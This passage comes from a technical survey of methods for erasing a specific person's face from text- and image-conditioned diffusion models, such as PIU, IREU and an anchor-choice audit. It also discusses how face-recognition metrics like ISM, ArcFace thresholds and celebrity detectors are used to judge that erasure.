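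The methods based on UCE mostly repeat its calculation. RECE performs the edit, searches for a new text vector that still produces the target, erases that too, and repeats this for several rounds. This lets it erase vectors that UCE misses, because UCE erases only those on its list. *Empty SPACE* (2026) also repeats the edit and makes the resulting matrix sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a method called EMCID combines training with closed-form updates to make more than 1,000 edits at once.

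MACE is harder to apply to other models because it depends on the noise levels of a diffusion model and needs a separate adapter for each person. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) considers it too resource-intensive and notes that it can't work on autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. The paper keeps UCE as a baseline because it needs no retraining and works on any model with linear cross-attention projections.

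## Removing a person from models that take a face instead of a name

ESD, UCE, MACE and the other methods described so far start from the person's name. If a generator takes a photograph instead of a name, a developer has to change how it responds to the person's face, including in photographs the developer has never seen.

### How a face takes the place of a name

*Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues, 2024) turns Stable Diffusion 1.5 into a model that takes a photo of a face instead of a name. A face-recognition network called ArcFace first converts the photo into a face embedding, a list of 512 numbers that is similar for different photos of the same person. Arc2Face then inserts the embedding into a fixed prompt, "photo of a … person", at the gap where a word's vector would normally go. The text encoder and cross-attention layers process the prompt as usual.

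Training used this one prompt for about 21 million images of a million people and adjusted both the text encoder and the U-Net. The text encoder effectively became a face encoder, and language no longer affects the finished model's output, so a developer has no name to blacklist or redirect to "man".

To check whether Arc2Face simply reproduces people from its training data, Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues gave it 500 computer-generated faces. They measured identity similarity, the cosine similarity between face embeddings. It averaged 0.74 between the output and the input face but only 0.37 between the output and the closest training image, which showed that the model had learned to draw whatever face it is given.

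A person's name is always the same string, but each photo of them gives a slightly different embedding. The embeddings of the target's photos occupy a small region, and an edit has to cover that region without reaching other people's regions.

### PIU: replacing one face with another

The idea of replacing a face with a chosen substitute comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. A method called GUIDE replaces the target's face with an average face, while *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) learns a separate substitute for each person.

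Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, brought this idea to Arc2Face. Their method, Proximity-guided Identity Unlearning, starts from ESD, which trains the model to move away from the target and past its unprompted prediction. In Arc2Face the unprompted prediction still leads to some generic face, and using it as the reference point made the images less realistic. PIU puts the prediction for an anchor, the face of another person, in its place:

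$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{forget}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_a) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_f) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_a)\big]$$

Here $c_f$ is the target's encoded face, $c_a$ is the anchor's, and $\theta^*$ are the original model's frozen weights. The forget loss is the squared difference between this value and the edited model's prediction for the target's face. Suppose the original model predicts 0.5 for one number in the latent when given the target's face and 0.3 when given the anchor's. With $\eta=1$, the edited model learns to predict $0.3 - (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.1$ for the target's face, which is farther from 0.5 than the anchor's 0.3 is.

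With $\eta=0$, the model would learn to predict 0.3, the anchor's own value, much as in concept ablation. This was too weak. In a test on ten people, identity similarity to the target fell only from 0.760 to 0.564. Raising $\eta$ to 1.5 lowered it to about 0.28, and $\eta=3$ lowered it to 0.185 but made the faces drawn for the target visibly worse. For their main comparison, Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues used $\eta=1$ with somewhat longer training.

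The forget loss alone would also change everyone else. PIU adds a preservation loss, which takes the faces of other people, $c_r$, and penalises any departure from the original model's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_r) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_r)\big\|^2$$

The default weight $\lambda$ is 10. The next table gives average identity similarities for several weights, from the same ten people.

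| Weight $\lambda$ | Target's images to the target | Other people's images to themselves | Other people's images to the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.229 | 0.395 |
| 5 | 0.213 | 0.700 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.280 | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.376 | 0.712 | 0.016 |

Without the preservation loss, the model forgot the target almost completely, but it forgot everyone else too, because it began to draw the anchor's features on all of them. With a weight of 5, the model forgot more of the target than with a weight of 10 and preserved other people nearly as well, so 10 is a reasonable choice but not clearly the best.

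PIU trains on random mixtures of the embeddings of the target's photos, to cover the whole region those embeddings occupy. One training step might use 50% of the first photo's embedding, 30% of the second's and 20% of the third's. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so every mixture lies between the embeddings of photos the developer already has. The embedding of a photo from an unusual angle could still fall outside that region. The latents in training are pure noise, so the procedure doesn't require the photos once the developer has computed their embeddings.

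PIU also limits which weights may change. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues measured how well each cross-attention layer distinguishes one person from another. PIU trains only the layers that did this best, which are in the middle of the U-Net and the adjacent blocks and make up 4.29% of the model's parameters. Training the entire network lowered the target's similarity further, to 0.134, but other people's similarity also fell sharply, to 0.294. Training all the cross-attention layers, 5.11% of the parameters, gave similarities close to those of the smaller set.

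### The test on 50 people

For the main experiment, the researchers used CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photos that was also part of Arc2Face's training data. Their copy had no identity labels, so they grouped the photos by face embedding, which gave 9,683 presumed individuals. They picked 50 of these by hand to balance race and gender, with an average of 15 photos each, and edited a fresh copy of Arc2Face for each person. They kept about a third of each person's photos out of training and used them for testing.

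Besides identity similarity they report SRK (Selective Removal and Keep), a measure from an earlier method called WID. It assigns each generated face to the person whose average embedding is closest. $\mathrm{Acc}_R$ is the share of other people's images that go to the right person, and $\mathrm{Acc}_U$ is the share of the target's images that still go to the target:

$$\mathrm{SRK} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_R}{\mathrm{Acc}_U + 0.01}$$

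SRK is about 1 for a model that has forgotten nothing and 100 for a perfect one, but the scale between them is very uneven. If a model keeps 98% of other people's images right, it scores 98 when none of the target's images are classified as the target, but only about 20 when one in 25 is. A score of 49 could mean that the target is gone and half of the other people's images are classified as the wrong person, or that 98% of the others are right and 1% of the target's images are still classified as the target. SRK should therefore be read alongside the two accuracies, or at least the similarities.

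The experiment measured image quality with kernel distance (KD) instead of FID, and did not use BRISQUE. Like FID, KD compares two sets of images, but Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues consider it more suitable for small samples. They report the change in KD after the edit, where lower is better.

| Model | Similarity, target | Similarity, others | SRK | KD change, target | KD change, others |
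|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.99 | – | – |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 5.23 | 8.14 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 3.69 | 1.26 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.28 | 4.35 | 3.36 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 | 88.96 | 8.12 | 0.39 |

PIU and WID removed the target about equally well, but WID, which has no preservation loss, severely damaged other people's likenesses. With PIU, the score for other people's likenesses fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. UCE, the closed-form edit of the key and value matrices, took at most six seconds per person, but its SRK of 1 means that nearly all the target's images were still matched to the target. SISS, a method for removing training images, made everyone's pictures worse. WID, UCE and SISS were not designed for Arc2Face, so the researchers had to adapt them, and a better adaptation might improve their results.

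PIU's image quality results are mixed, although the paper states that it beats all earlier methods on every metric. PIU has the smallest KD change in the table for other people but the largest for the target. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues attribute this mainly to $\eta$, which pushes the prediction past the anchor. A second quality score, eDifFIQA, fell only from 0.76 to 0.75 for both groups. That score estimates how suitable a face is for recognition software, so it could miss oddities that a viewer would notice.

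### How far away the replacement face should be

The developer still has to pick the anchor. If the anchor looks too much like the target, the two predictions in PIU's formula are nearly equal and training changes almost nothing. If the anchor is extremely different, Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues expect the path between the two faces to cross regions that contain no training faces, which would lower image quality. They average the embeddings of each person's photos, keep the candidates whose similarity to the target is between 0.19 and 0.21, and pick one at random. A similarity of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees.

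An audit from August 2026 examined this choice separately. Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, uses "target" for the replacement face, in other words the anchor. Tok first tried to reproduce PIU from its published settings, without official code, and did not reach a usable balance between forgetting and retention. Tok allows that the reimplementation may have been at fault. The audit therefore tests a different edit, a small adapter placed between ArcFace and Arc2Face:

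$$A(x) = \mathrm{normalize}\big(x + U(Dx)\big)$$

The matrix $D$ compresses the 512 numbers of the embedding $x$ to eight, and $U$ expands them into a correction. Training adjusts these 8,192 weights so that the target's embeddings move to the anchor and other people's stay in place. Arc2Face doesn't change, so anyone with the model can remove the adapter and get the person back. Tok therefore describes the method as redirection, not erasure.

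The benchmark is deliberately difficult. Out of 5,956 people in CelebA, a larger celebrity collection, Tok chose the 30 whose three nearest neighbours resemble them most, and used those neighbours as the only candidates for the anchor. The adapter also had to preserve all three neighbours and three randomly chosen people. An image counted as showing the target if the target was the closest of the seven people and the similarity was at least 0.1465, which only 1% of pairs of different people reach. To check that the results didn't depend on ArcFace, Tok scored the same images with AdaFace, a separately trained recogniser.

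| Anchor chosen from the three neighbours | Mean similarity to the target | Targets fully forgotten | Images still matched to the target (ArcFace) | The same (AdaFace) | Other people's images matched correctly (ArcFace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.87 | 9 of 30 | 51.9% | 49.5% | 88.8% |
| Random | 0.55 | 20 of 30 | 25.8% | 22.9% | 88.9% |
| Middle | 0.34 | 28 of 30 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
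| Least similar | 0.29 | 30 of 30 | 0% | 0% | 88.9% |

The more distant anchors removed the target without worsening the average for other people. The recogniser correctly matched 94% of the anchor person's own images when the anchor was the least similar choice, against 54% when it was the nearest. AdaFace gave the same ordering. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues also rescored their images with AdaFace, and PIU's average similarity to the target stayed at 0.31.

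However, an average of 0.87 is very high for two different people. In CelebA-HQ, Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that photos with a similarity above 0.6 almost always showed the same person. Tok compares averages over several photos, which tend to score higher than single photos, but some of the nearest neighbours may still be the same celebrity under two labels. Redirecting a target to such a neighbour would fail because both are the same person. This problem is less likely to affect the comparison between the middle and least similar anchors. The difference there is small, with 28 of 30 targets forgotten using the middle anchor and all 30 using the least similar one.

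Both papers conclude that an anchor can be too close to the target. Tok presents the audit as a challenge to earlier work that favours nearby anchors, but PIU doesn't choose the nearest face, and its anchor similarity of 0.2 is lower than that of the best anchors in the audit. Tok's "least similar" anchors, at 0.29, are roughly as close to the target as an ordinary person's three nearest neighbours in CelebA, which have an average similarity of about 0.27.

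The papers differ on whether a more distant anchor does more harm to the model. PIU's evidence that it does is thin. In a test on 20 people, moving the anchor from 0.2 to 0.1 lowered the target's similarity from 0.392 to 0.289 and left other people's at 0.71. SRK rose from 46.6 to 65.8, although the paper's text describes it as falling with distance. The clearest sign of harm was KD for other people, which rose from 0.269 to 0.468. But an anchor at 0.3 scored 0.464, so KD doesn't rise steadily with distance and the difference may be largely noise. Tok found no added harm, but tested nothing farther away than the closest lookalikes.

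More distant anchors are worth trying because even a perfect portrait of an anchor at similarity 0.29 will have a similarity of about 0.29 to the target. With Tok's least similar anchors, the median similarity between the generated face and the target was 0.23, still above the threshold of 0.1465. Those images counted as forgotten because they matched the anchor even more closely. PIU's average of 0.31 would also exceed the threshold, if the two papers' versions of ArcFace give comparable scores. By Tok's calibration, 99% of pairs of different people fall below 0.1465, so a stranger picked at random would usually be farther from the target than PIU's default anchor, but neither paper tried one.

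Whatever the distance, the anchor shouldn't be a real person who hasn't agreed to it. Tok warns that redirecting one person's face to another's can shift the risk of misuse to the second person, and recommends using synthetic faces or those of people who have consented. The anchors in both experiments were other celebrities from the same photo collections.

### IREU: changing only the part that reads the photograph

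Arc2Face generates a portrait but doesn't let the user describe the scene. Customised portrait generators such as FastComposer and PhotoMaker accept a photograph and a text prompt, so a user can supply a colleague's picture and describe any situation. A CLIP image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding that determines the face, while the text determines the rest. In *IREU*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) retrain this encoder and leave the diffusion model unchanged.

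IREU (Identity-Related Encoder-Only Unlearning) needs one photo of the target. Face-swap software puts someone else's face into it and keeps the pose, hair and background. The original encoder turns both versions into embeddings, $z$ for the real photo and $z_f$ for the swapped one. Since the two pictures differ mainly in identity, the numbers that change most should be the ones that carry identity. IREU selects the 40% with the largest change and computes a new embedding for the target:

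$$\tilde z = z + \alpha\,\big(M \odot (z - z_f)\big)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the selected numbers and 0 for the others, and $\alpha$ is 100. If a selected number is 0.5 for the real photo and 0.4 for the swapped one, its new value is $0.5 + 100 \times 0.1 = 10.5$. The shift moves the embedding away from the swapped face, which therefore isn't an anchor, and the developer doesn't choose who appears instead. The developer then trains the encoder to output $\tilde z$ for the target's photo and its original embeddings for photos of other people.

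The selection depends only moderately on whose face goes into the swap. When Shi and colleagues tried ten different faces for the same target, pairs of selections shared an average of 70% of their entries, compared with the 40% expected by chance.

Shi and colleagues tested IREU on FastComposer by removing either one person or five people at once. They compared it with two other methods. The first, BIA, edits the middle of the U-Net, and they reimplemented it for Stable Diffusion. The second, their own simple baseline, pushes the target's whole embedding away from its original value, without a mask. In the table, the first two similarities compare generated faces with photos of the target, and the third compares other people's images before and after the edit.

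| People removed | Method | Target, training photo | Target, unseen photos | Others, before and after | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | BIA | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.14 |
| One | Baseline | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.33 |
| One | IREU | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| Five | BIA | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 2.76 |
| Five | Baseline | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 28.37 |
| Five | IREU | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.59 |

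The column for unseen photos is the most relevant to real misuse, because a stranger will rarely have the picture the developer used. IREU's score rises from almost zero to 0.15 on these photos, so the edit works less completely on them. It still removes most of the likeness, since faces generated for people the model should keep have a similarity of about 0.55 to the input photo. These scores come from a different recogniser, CurricularFace, so they aren't comparable with the ArcFace scores for PIU.

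Human judgements also favoured IREU over BIA. Shi and colleagues showed 54 participants pairs of images from before and after the edit and asked whether both were of the same person. With one person removed, participants said yes for 7% of IREU's pairs and 28% of BIA's. With five removed, they said yes for 12.5% and 59%.

The baseline forgot the targets about as well as IREU, but with five people removed it also forgot nearly everyone else, and FID rose by 28.37, compared with 1.59 for IREU. When the researchers let the mask select more than 40% of the numbers, FID rose further, which supports their view that the restriction protects the other images. The FID figures cover only people the model should keep, so they don't measure how natural the target's replacement looks.

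Because the edit is confined to the encoder, it also works in other generators that use the same encoder. Shi and colleagues put the edited encoder into PhotoMaker without further training. Images from before and after the edit had a similarity of 0.14 for the targets and 0.84 for other people. A company could therefore apply one removal to several products, but someone who runs the generator on their own computer can as easily put the original encoder back. The edit also leaves the text encoder and the U-Net unchanged, so if the target is famous enough that Stable Diffusion can generate them by name, a prompt with that name may still produce the face.

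## Measuring whether the person's face is gone

Most claims that a model has forgotten someone rest on a number from face-recognition software. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues report that PIU lowered the average similarity between Arc2Face's output and the target from 0.78 to 0.31. It isn't obvious how much of the person is left at 0.31, because that depends on the recogniser, its reference photos, and sometimes how the researchers handled images that contained no face.

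### From a batch of images to one score

The usual measure, Identity Score Matching (ISM), comes from *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023), which adds faint noise to a person's photos before they go online so that anyone who trains DreamBooth on them gets bad pictures. To test this, the researchers generated 30 images for each model and prompt and ran a face detector on them. They used ArcFace to turn each detected face into an embedding, then compared it with the average embedding of the person's clean photos.

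Before ArcFace can do this, software has to align the face. It locates five points, normally the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales the picture until these points sit in standard positions. ArcFace receives a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. Let $f(x_i)$ be the embedding of the face in image $i$, $\bar r$ the average of the reference embeddings, and $N$ the number of images with a face. Then

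$$\mathrm{ISM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f(x_i)\cdot\bar r}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|\bar r\|}$$

Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which can range from −1, for embeddings that point in opposite directions, to 1, for embeddings that point in the same direction. *Anti-DreamBooth* calls it a cosine distance, but a higher value means a closer match.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and two reference photos gave $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their average is $(0.8, 0.4)$, which has length 0.89. Three generated faces at $(0.8, 0.6)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ then have similarities of 0.98, 0.45 and −0.18 to this average, so the ISM is 0.42.

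Some researchers compare the generated image with each reference photo and then average the similarities. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) does this with four reference photos. If all the embeddings have length 1, the resulting score equals the similarity to $\bar r$ multiplied by the length of $\bar r$, which is below 1 whenever the reference photos differ. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same images. In the small example, this method gives 0.37 instead of 0.42. With four reference photos whose similarity to one another is 0.71, the length of $\bar r$ is 0.88, and an ISM of 0.60 becomes 0.53.

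### How ArcFace separates faces

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, trained the network to name the people in a large photo collection. One of their training sets had 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. During training, each of these people has a centre, a vector of the same size as an embedding. The procedure scales centres and embeddings to length 1, so only the angle $\theta_j$ between a photo and person $j$'s centre matters. An ordinary classifier would turn the cosines of these angles into probabilities with a softmax. ArcFace first adds a margin $m$ to the angle for the correct person, $y$:

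$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The scale $s$ is 64 and the margin $m$ is 0.5 radians, or about 28.6 degrees. Suppose a photo lies 40 degrees from its own person's centre and 65 degrees from the only other person's. The cosines are 0.77 and 0.42. Without the margin, multiplying them by 64 and applying the softmax would give the right person a probability of almost exactly 1, leaving training almost nothing to correct. The margin turns 40 degrees into 68.6, whose cosine is 0.36. The probability drops to about 2%, and training keeps pulling the photo towards its centre. To satisfy the loss, a photo must lie at least 28.6 degrees closer to its own centre than to anyone else's.

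After training, only the part that computes embeddings is needed, and it also works on people who weren't in the training set. Deng and colleagues tested this on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photos of 5,749 people. With a smaller version of the network, photos lay on average 28 degrees from their person's mean embedding, and the closest other person's mean embedding was on average 67 degrees away. These angles correspond to similarities of 0.88 and 0.40, so in a collection of a few thousand people, most faces have a lookalike with a fairly high score.

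### When two faces count as the same person

Photos of two different people rarely have a cosine similarity of exactly zero. Even random directions in 512 dimensions have cosines that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and faces scatter more widely because some people look alike. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) reports a mean ArcFace similarity of 0.04 for pairs of different people of the same gender and race, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Two photos of the same person averaged 0.71, with the same standard deviation.

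To decide whether two faces match, researchers choose a false match rate, the share of pairs of strangers they will accept as the same person, and set the threshold at the similarity score that only this share reaches. Cooper and Farid fitted a bell curve to the strangers' scores and read the thresholds from it. Their mean and standard deviation give a threshold of about 0.23 for a false match rate of 1 in 100, and about 0.42 for 1 in a million. Even at 0.42, they estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 pairs of photos of the same person would fail to match. However, they used clear frontal photos, and generated portraits are often less clear or show the face at an angle.

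Thresholds in other papers vary widely. Tok's audit used 0.1465, which allows one false match in 100. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of recognition at low resolution, used 0.356, which allows one in 10,000. *LAFR* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged photos of faces, describes 0.6 as the conventional threshold, which would reject about 8% of genuine pairs by Cooper and Farid's figures. Part of the variation comes from the choice of test pairs, and some may come from different versions of ArcFace, so a threshold from one paper may not suit another.

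In their terms, a single comparison score of 0.31 would be more than three standard deviations above the average score for strangers and five below the average for genuine pairs. It would exceed Tok's threshold but not the one in *Peepers & Pixels*. A high threshold makes sense at a passport gate, where letting in the wrong person is the more serious mistake. In unlearning, the more serious mistake is declaring a recognisable face gone, so a lower threshold is the stricter test.

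An average can also hide failures. If 90 images score 0.05 and ten score 0.65, the mean is 0.11, in the range expected for a stranger, but one image in ten still shows the person. Scores can vary even for the same face and task. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT fill in the masked half of one senator's face 100 times, the similarities to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. The share of images above a stated threshold is therefore worth reporting alongside the mean.

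### The celebrity detector

For famous targets, many researchers skip reference photos and use a classifier that outputs a name. The most common one comes from the animated-image site GIPHY (2019), which built it to label its own library. The company found more than 2,300 celebrities among its 50,000 most frequent searches and trained a recognition network on their pictures. A separate program first finds the faces, and the network then assigns each a name and a confidence score.

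GIPHY advertises 98% accuracy for its detector, and later papers repeat the figure. But GIPHY's description of the test gives a narrower result of 98% precision at 75% coverage on a set of almost 1,000 popular celebrities. This means the detector was right 98% of the time on the three quarters of cases where it gave an answer. If it gives no confident answer for a generated image, the target may be gone, or the image may be one of the harder cases.

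*Target accuracy* is the share of the target's images to which the detector gives the target's name. Lu and colleagues count only its top guess and combine the result with the accuracy for retained celebrities:

$$H_c = \frac{2}{(1-\mathrm{Acc}_e)^{-1}+(\mathrm{Acc}_s)^{-1}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_e$ is the accuracy for erased people and $\mathrm{Acc}_s$ for retained ones. MACE's accuracies of 4.3% and 84.6% give an $H_c$ of 89.8%. The weighted-sum version erased people almost perfectly, but its damage to retained ones lowers its score to 48.7%. Because $H_c$ is a harmonic mean, a method can't score high by doing well on only erasure or only retention.

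The detector's top guess shows whether the target scores higher than every other name on the list. If a generated face had a similarity of 0.45 to the target and 0.47 to a lookalike on the list, the detector would output the lookalike's name and the image would count as forgotten, though many viewers would recognise the target. The opposite error, where a generic face gets the target's name by chance, should be rarer because the list has 2,300 names. The detector also can't be used for private individuals, who aren't on the list.

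### Vision-language models and CLIP

A vision-language model can answer written questions about images, so a researcher can ask it whether a picture shows a given person or how strong the resemblance is. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) use such a rating, which they call a GPT-score, to judge celebrity removal. They report that training on varied prompts improved the score by roughly 50% over training on the name alone. That improvement doesn't directly give the share of images in which people would still recognise the celebrity.

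In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) measure the accuracy of this kind of judge. They show a vision-language model three images that the original generator made for a prompt, then a new image for the same prompt, and have it reason step by step about whether the concept is present. One model was right for 83.2% of images of Disney characters and 82.5% of images in artists' styles. Another was right for 85.1% and 76.1%, respectively. They didn't use this method for faces because the GIPHY detector already covered their ten celebrities, so the judge's accuracy on people could be higher or lower.

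With error rates of 15% or more, such a judge can distinguish a method that removes a concept from one that barely affects it, but probably not a method that leaves the concept in 1% of images from one that leaves it in 4%. Moon and colleagues similarly trust the scores more for comparing methods than as absolute values. A vision-language model may also respond to a hairstyle, a stage costume or the Oval Office in the background, which helps when testing whether a viewer would take the picture for the target but is a drawback when measuring the face itself.

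The CLIP score is easier to compute. CLIP converts an image and a text into embeddings, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two, usually multiplied by 100. Lu and colleagues used it to test the removal of 100 artists' styles, with prompts such as "Image in the style of" followed by a name. The original model scored 29.6 and the strongest removal 19.7, so the useful range was only about ten points.

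The CLIP score is a weak test of whether a person's face is gone. In "a portrait of Brad Pitt", the words "a portrait of" match any man's portrait, so much of the score should remain even if the face changes completely. The score can also fall because the picture is no longer a portrait, and it isn't independent of early Stable Diffusion models, which use CLIP's text encoder. Lu and colleagues used the GIPHY celebrity detector, which is the better choice when the person is on its list.

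### Images without a face

Suppose an edited model generates 100 images for the target's name. The detector finds no face in 50 of them, and the other 50 have a similarity of 0.6. If the researchers leave out the images without a face, the average is 0.6 and the edit seems to have failed. If they count those images as zero, the average is 0.3 and the edit looks half successful.

*Anti-DreamBooth* reports the two quantities separately. Its Face Detection Failure Rate is the share of images without a detectable face, and ISM is averaged over the rest. In one test, the added noise raised the failure rate from 7% to 63% and lowered ISM from 0.63 to 0.33. If missing faces had counted as zero, ISM would have fallen from 0.59 to 0.12. A high failure rate also leaves few faces to average: in another test it reached 80%, which leaves about six faces out of 30 images for each model.

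When the target's images are scored, counting missing faces as zero rewards a model that produces smears or empty rooms. For people the model should keep, leaving images without a detected face out of the average hides damage. Half of an actor's portraits could lose their face while the average stayed at 0.6. It therefore makes sense to report the face-detection failure rate for both groups. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, already compute ISM separately for the removed person and the retained one, and the failure rate could be split in the same way.

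Target accuracy has the same ambiguity. If 40 of 100 images have no face and the detector recognises the target in six, the result is 6% of all images or 10% of those with a face. Moon and colleagues report the share of all images that contain the target, so an image without a face counts in the method's favour. This matters especially for ESD. When Lu and colleagues erased celebrities with either version of ESD, fewer of the images for those names contained a face. They describe such outputs as unpredictable, but the outputs would have counted as successes if target accuracy were the only measure.

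A detector can also find no face for harmless reasons. The person may have their back to the viewer, or the detector may fail on a sketch, and the original model produces such images too. In *Anti-DreamBooth*, models trained on clean photos produced images with no detectable face 21% of the time for the prompt "a dslr portrait of sks person". A reader needs the original model's rate of images with no detected face to tell how much of the edited model's rate the edit caused.

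### What the score is compared with

Reference images can be real photos of the person or images generated by the original model. Comparing the output with real photos tests whether it looks like the person. Comparing it with the original model's images tests whether it has changed. If the original likeness was poor, the output can change without looking any less like the person.

IREU's results depend on which reference images are used. When Shi and colleagues removed one person, the similarity was 0.15 to unseen photos and 0.21 to images the model generated before the edit. IREU scored slightly lower than the simple baseline against the photos, but the baseline scored much lower, at 0.03, against the pre-edit images. Images from before and after an edit can share pose, lighting and composition, and Cooper and Farid caution that such matches may inflate similarity scores. Because the baseline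 alters the whole embedding, its low score may partly reflect changes to the entire picture, not just the face.

Unseen photos are the best reference for a privacy claim, and a real photo of the target should be scored the same way for comparison. The real photo will score below 1. In *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025), which uses a recogniser called FaceNet, real photos' similarity to the same person's average ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.87. A generated image can score higher than a real photo, as one face-swapping program's output did in *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a paper on transferring faces between images that compares each result with 24 photos of the person that the method hasn't used. A generated face may be closer to the average of someone's photos than any single photo is, so a rise in a retained person's score after an edit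 doesn't prove a better likeness.

How often the original model draws the person recognisably matters just as much. If it does so in only 10% of images, a fall to 2% removes little. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 200 celebrities whom the GIPHY detector recognised in more than 99% of their portraits from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the test itself, the detector's accuracy on the original model's images of the half to be erased was slightly lower, at 96.5%, perhaps because the prompts also asked for sketches and oil paintings. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* takes its 50 targets from the same list.

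Moon and colleagues measured a much lower baseline accuracy. With about 10,000 varied prompts for each of ten celebrities, the detector found the target in 62.8% of the images from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two studies used different people and different prompts, and it isn't clear which explains more of the gap. Reducing target accuracy to 5% therefore means a drop of over 90 points in the other study but fewer than 60 in this one. We also can't infer much from hand-picked celebrities about the larger number of people whom the model draws only approximately. For them, a small change could be enough to push the face below a threshold.

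### Scoring with the recogniser that guided the edit

If a training procedure uses a recogniser's score, the model can learn to change whatever that recogniser is sensitive to, including details a human viewer hardly notices. That recogniser's score will then indicate success. *LAFR* calls this metric leakage and, to avoid it, uses ArcFace only for evaluation. *MYSTIQUE* measures identity with three recognisers and gives most prominence to ArcFace, the only one not used in its training losses.

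PIU has a version of this circularity problem, because ArcFace supplies Arc2Face's input, guides the choice of anchor and then measures the result. The problem is less severe than it could be, since PIU's loss contains no ArcFace score. AdaFace also gives a matching result, which is good evidence that PIU didn't merely exploit a quirk of ArcFace. But AdaFace also learns with a margin loss, so the two recognisers could fail in the same ways. IREU avoids the most direct form of circularity because it edits a CLIP encoder and uses a separate face recogniser to score the result.

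### What a low score can mean

*Anti-DreamBooth* includes two cases with the same ISM but very different pictures. In the first, the researchers added very strong noise to the person's photos before training. In the second, they used the normal amount of noise, trained DreamBooth with the prompt "a dslr portrait of sks person" and tested it with "a photo of sks person". The table's quality score comes from software that rates how usable a face image is, and higher is better.

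| Case | Images without a detectable face | ISM | Face quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photos | 7% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Very strong noise | 80% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Normal noise, different training prompt | 7% | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The first of the two noisy models mostly produced ruined images, and the second produced well-formed faces of somebody else. Both are acceptable for protecting photos, since *Anti-DreamBooth* counts awful quality, an unrecognisable subject and the wrong identity all as successes. Unlearning research borrowed the score from this work, but in unlearning a ruined face is a failure, because the edited model should still draw a normal picture.

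For methods that replace the person with an anchor, measuring similarity to that anchor helps distinguish a successful replacement from a distorted face. *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (2025) measures similarity both to the protected person and to the intended replacement. A successful replacement should score low on the first and high on the second. One older method scored low on both because its faces were distorted.

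Neither number measures whether the substitute suits the prompt. Heng and Soh's two substitutes for Brad Pitt, a middle-aged man and a clown, could both score as a stranger's face would. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues warn that steering a face towards Arc2Face's unprompted prediction can change attributes other than identity. If the target's name now produces a woman instead of a man, or a child instead of an adult, ISM will be low and won't reflect the change.

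Deng and colleagues found that differences in age and pose considerably widen the angle between the embeddings of photos of the same person. An edited model that drew the target 30 years older could therefore get a lower similarity score while the person stayed recognisable. A small face can also lower the score. In *Peepers & Pixels*, ArcFace matched at least 96.9% of same-person pairs when the pupils were 10 pixels or more apart, but only 18.8% when they were 5 pixels apart. An edit that makes the model show the target farther from the camera may therefore lower the score because the face is too small for ArcFace to recognise.

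People can catch some of these errors. *Anti-DreamBooth* had 40 participants look at sets of six images and count how many showed the right person. The average was 3.70 for models trained on clean photos and 1.16 for models trained on protected ones. With protected photos, nearly one image in five still passed for the person, although the paper's automatic test of the same method detected no face in 63% of images and gave an ISM of only 0.33 for the rest.

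## Testing with descriptions as well as the name

Face recognisers and celebrity detectors can only score the images that researchers generate, and many researchers use prompts that name the person, like "a photo of Brad Pitt". An edited model can pass this test because it has forgotten Pitt's face, or because it can still draw him but no longer does so when the prompt contains his name.

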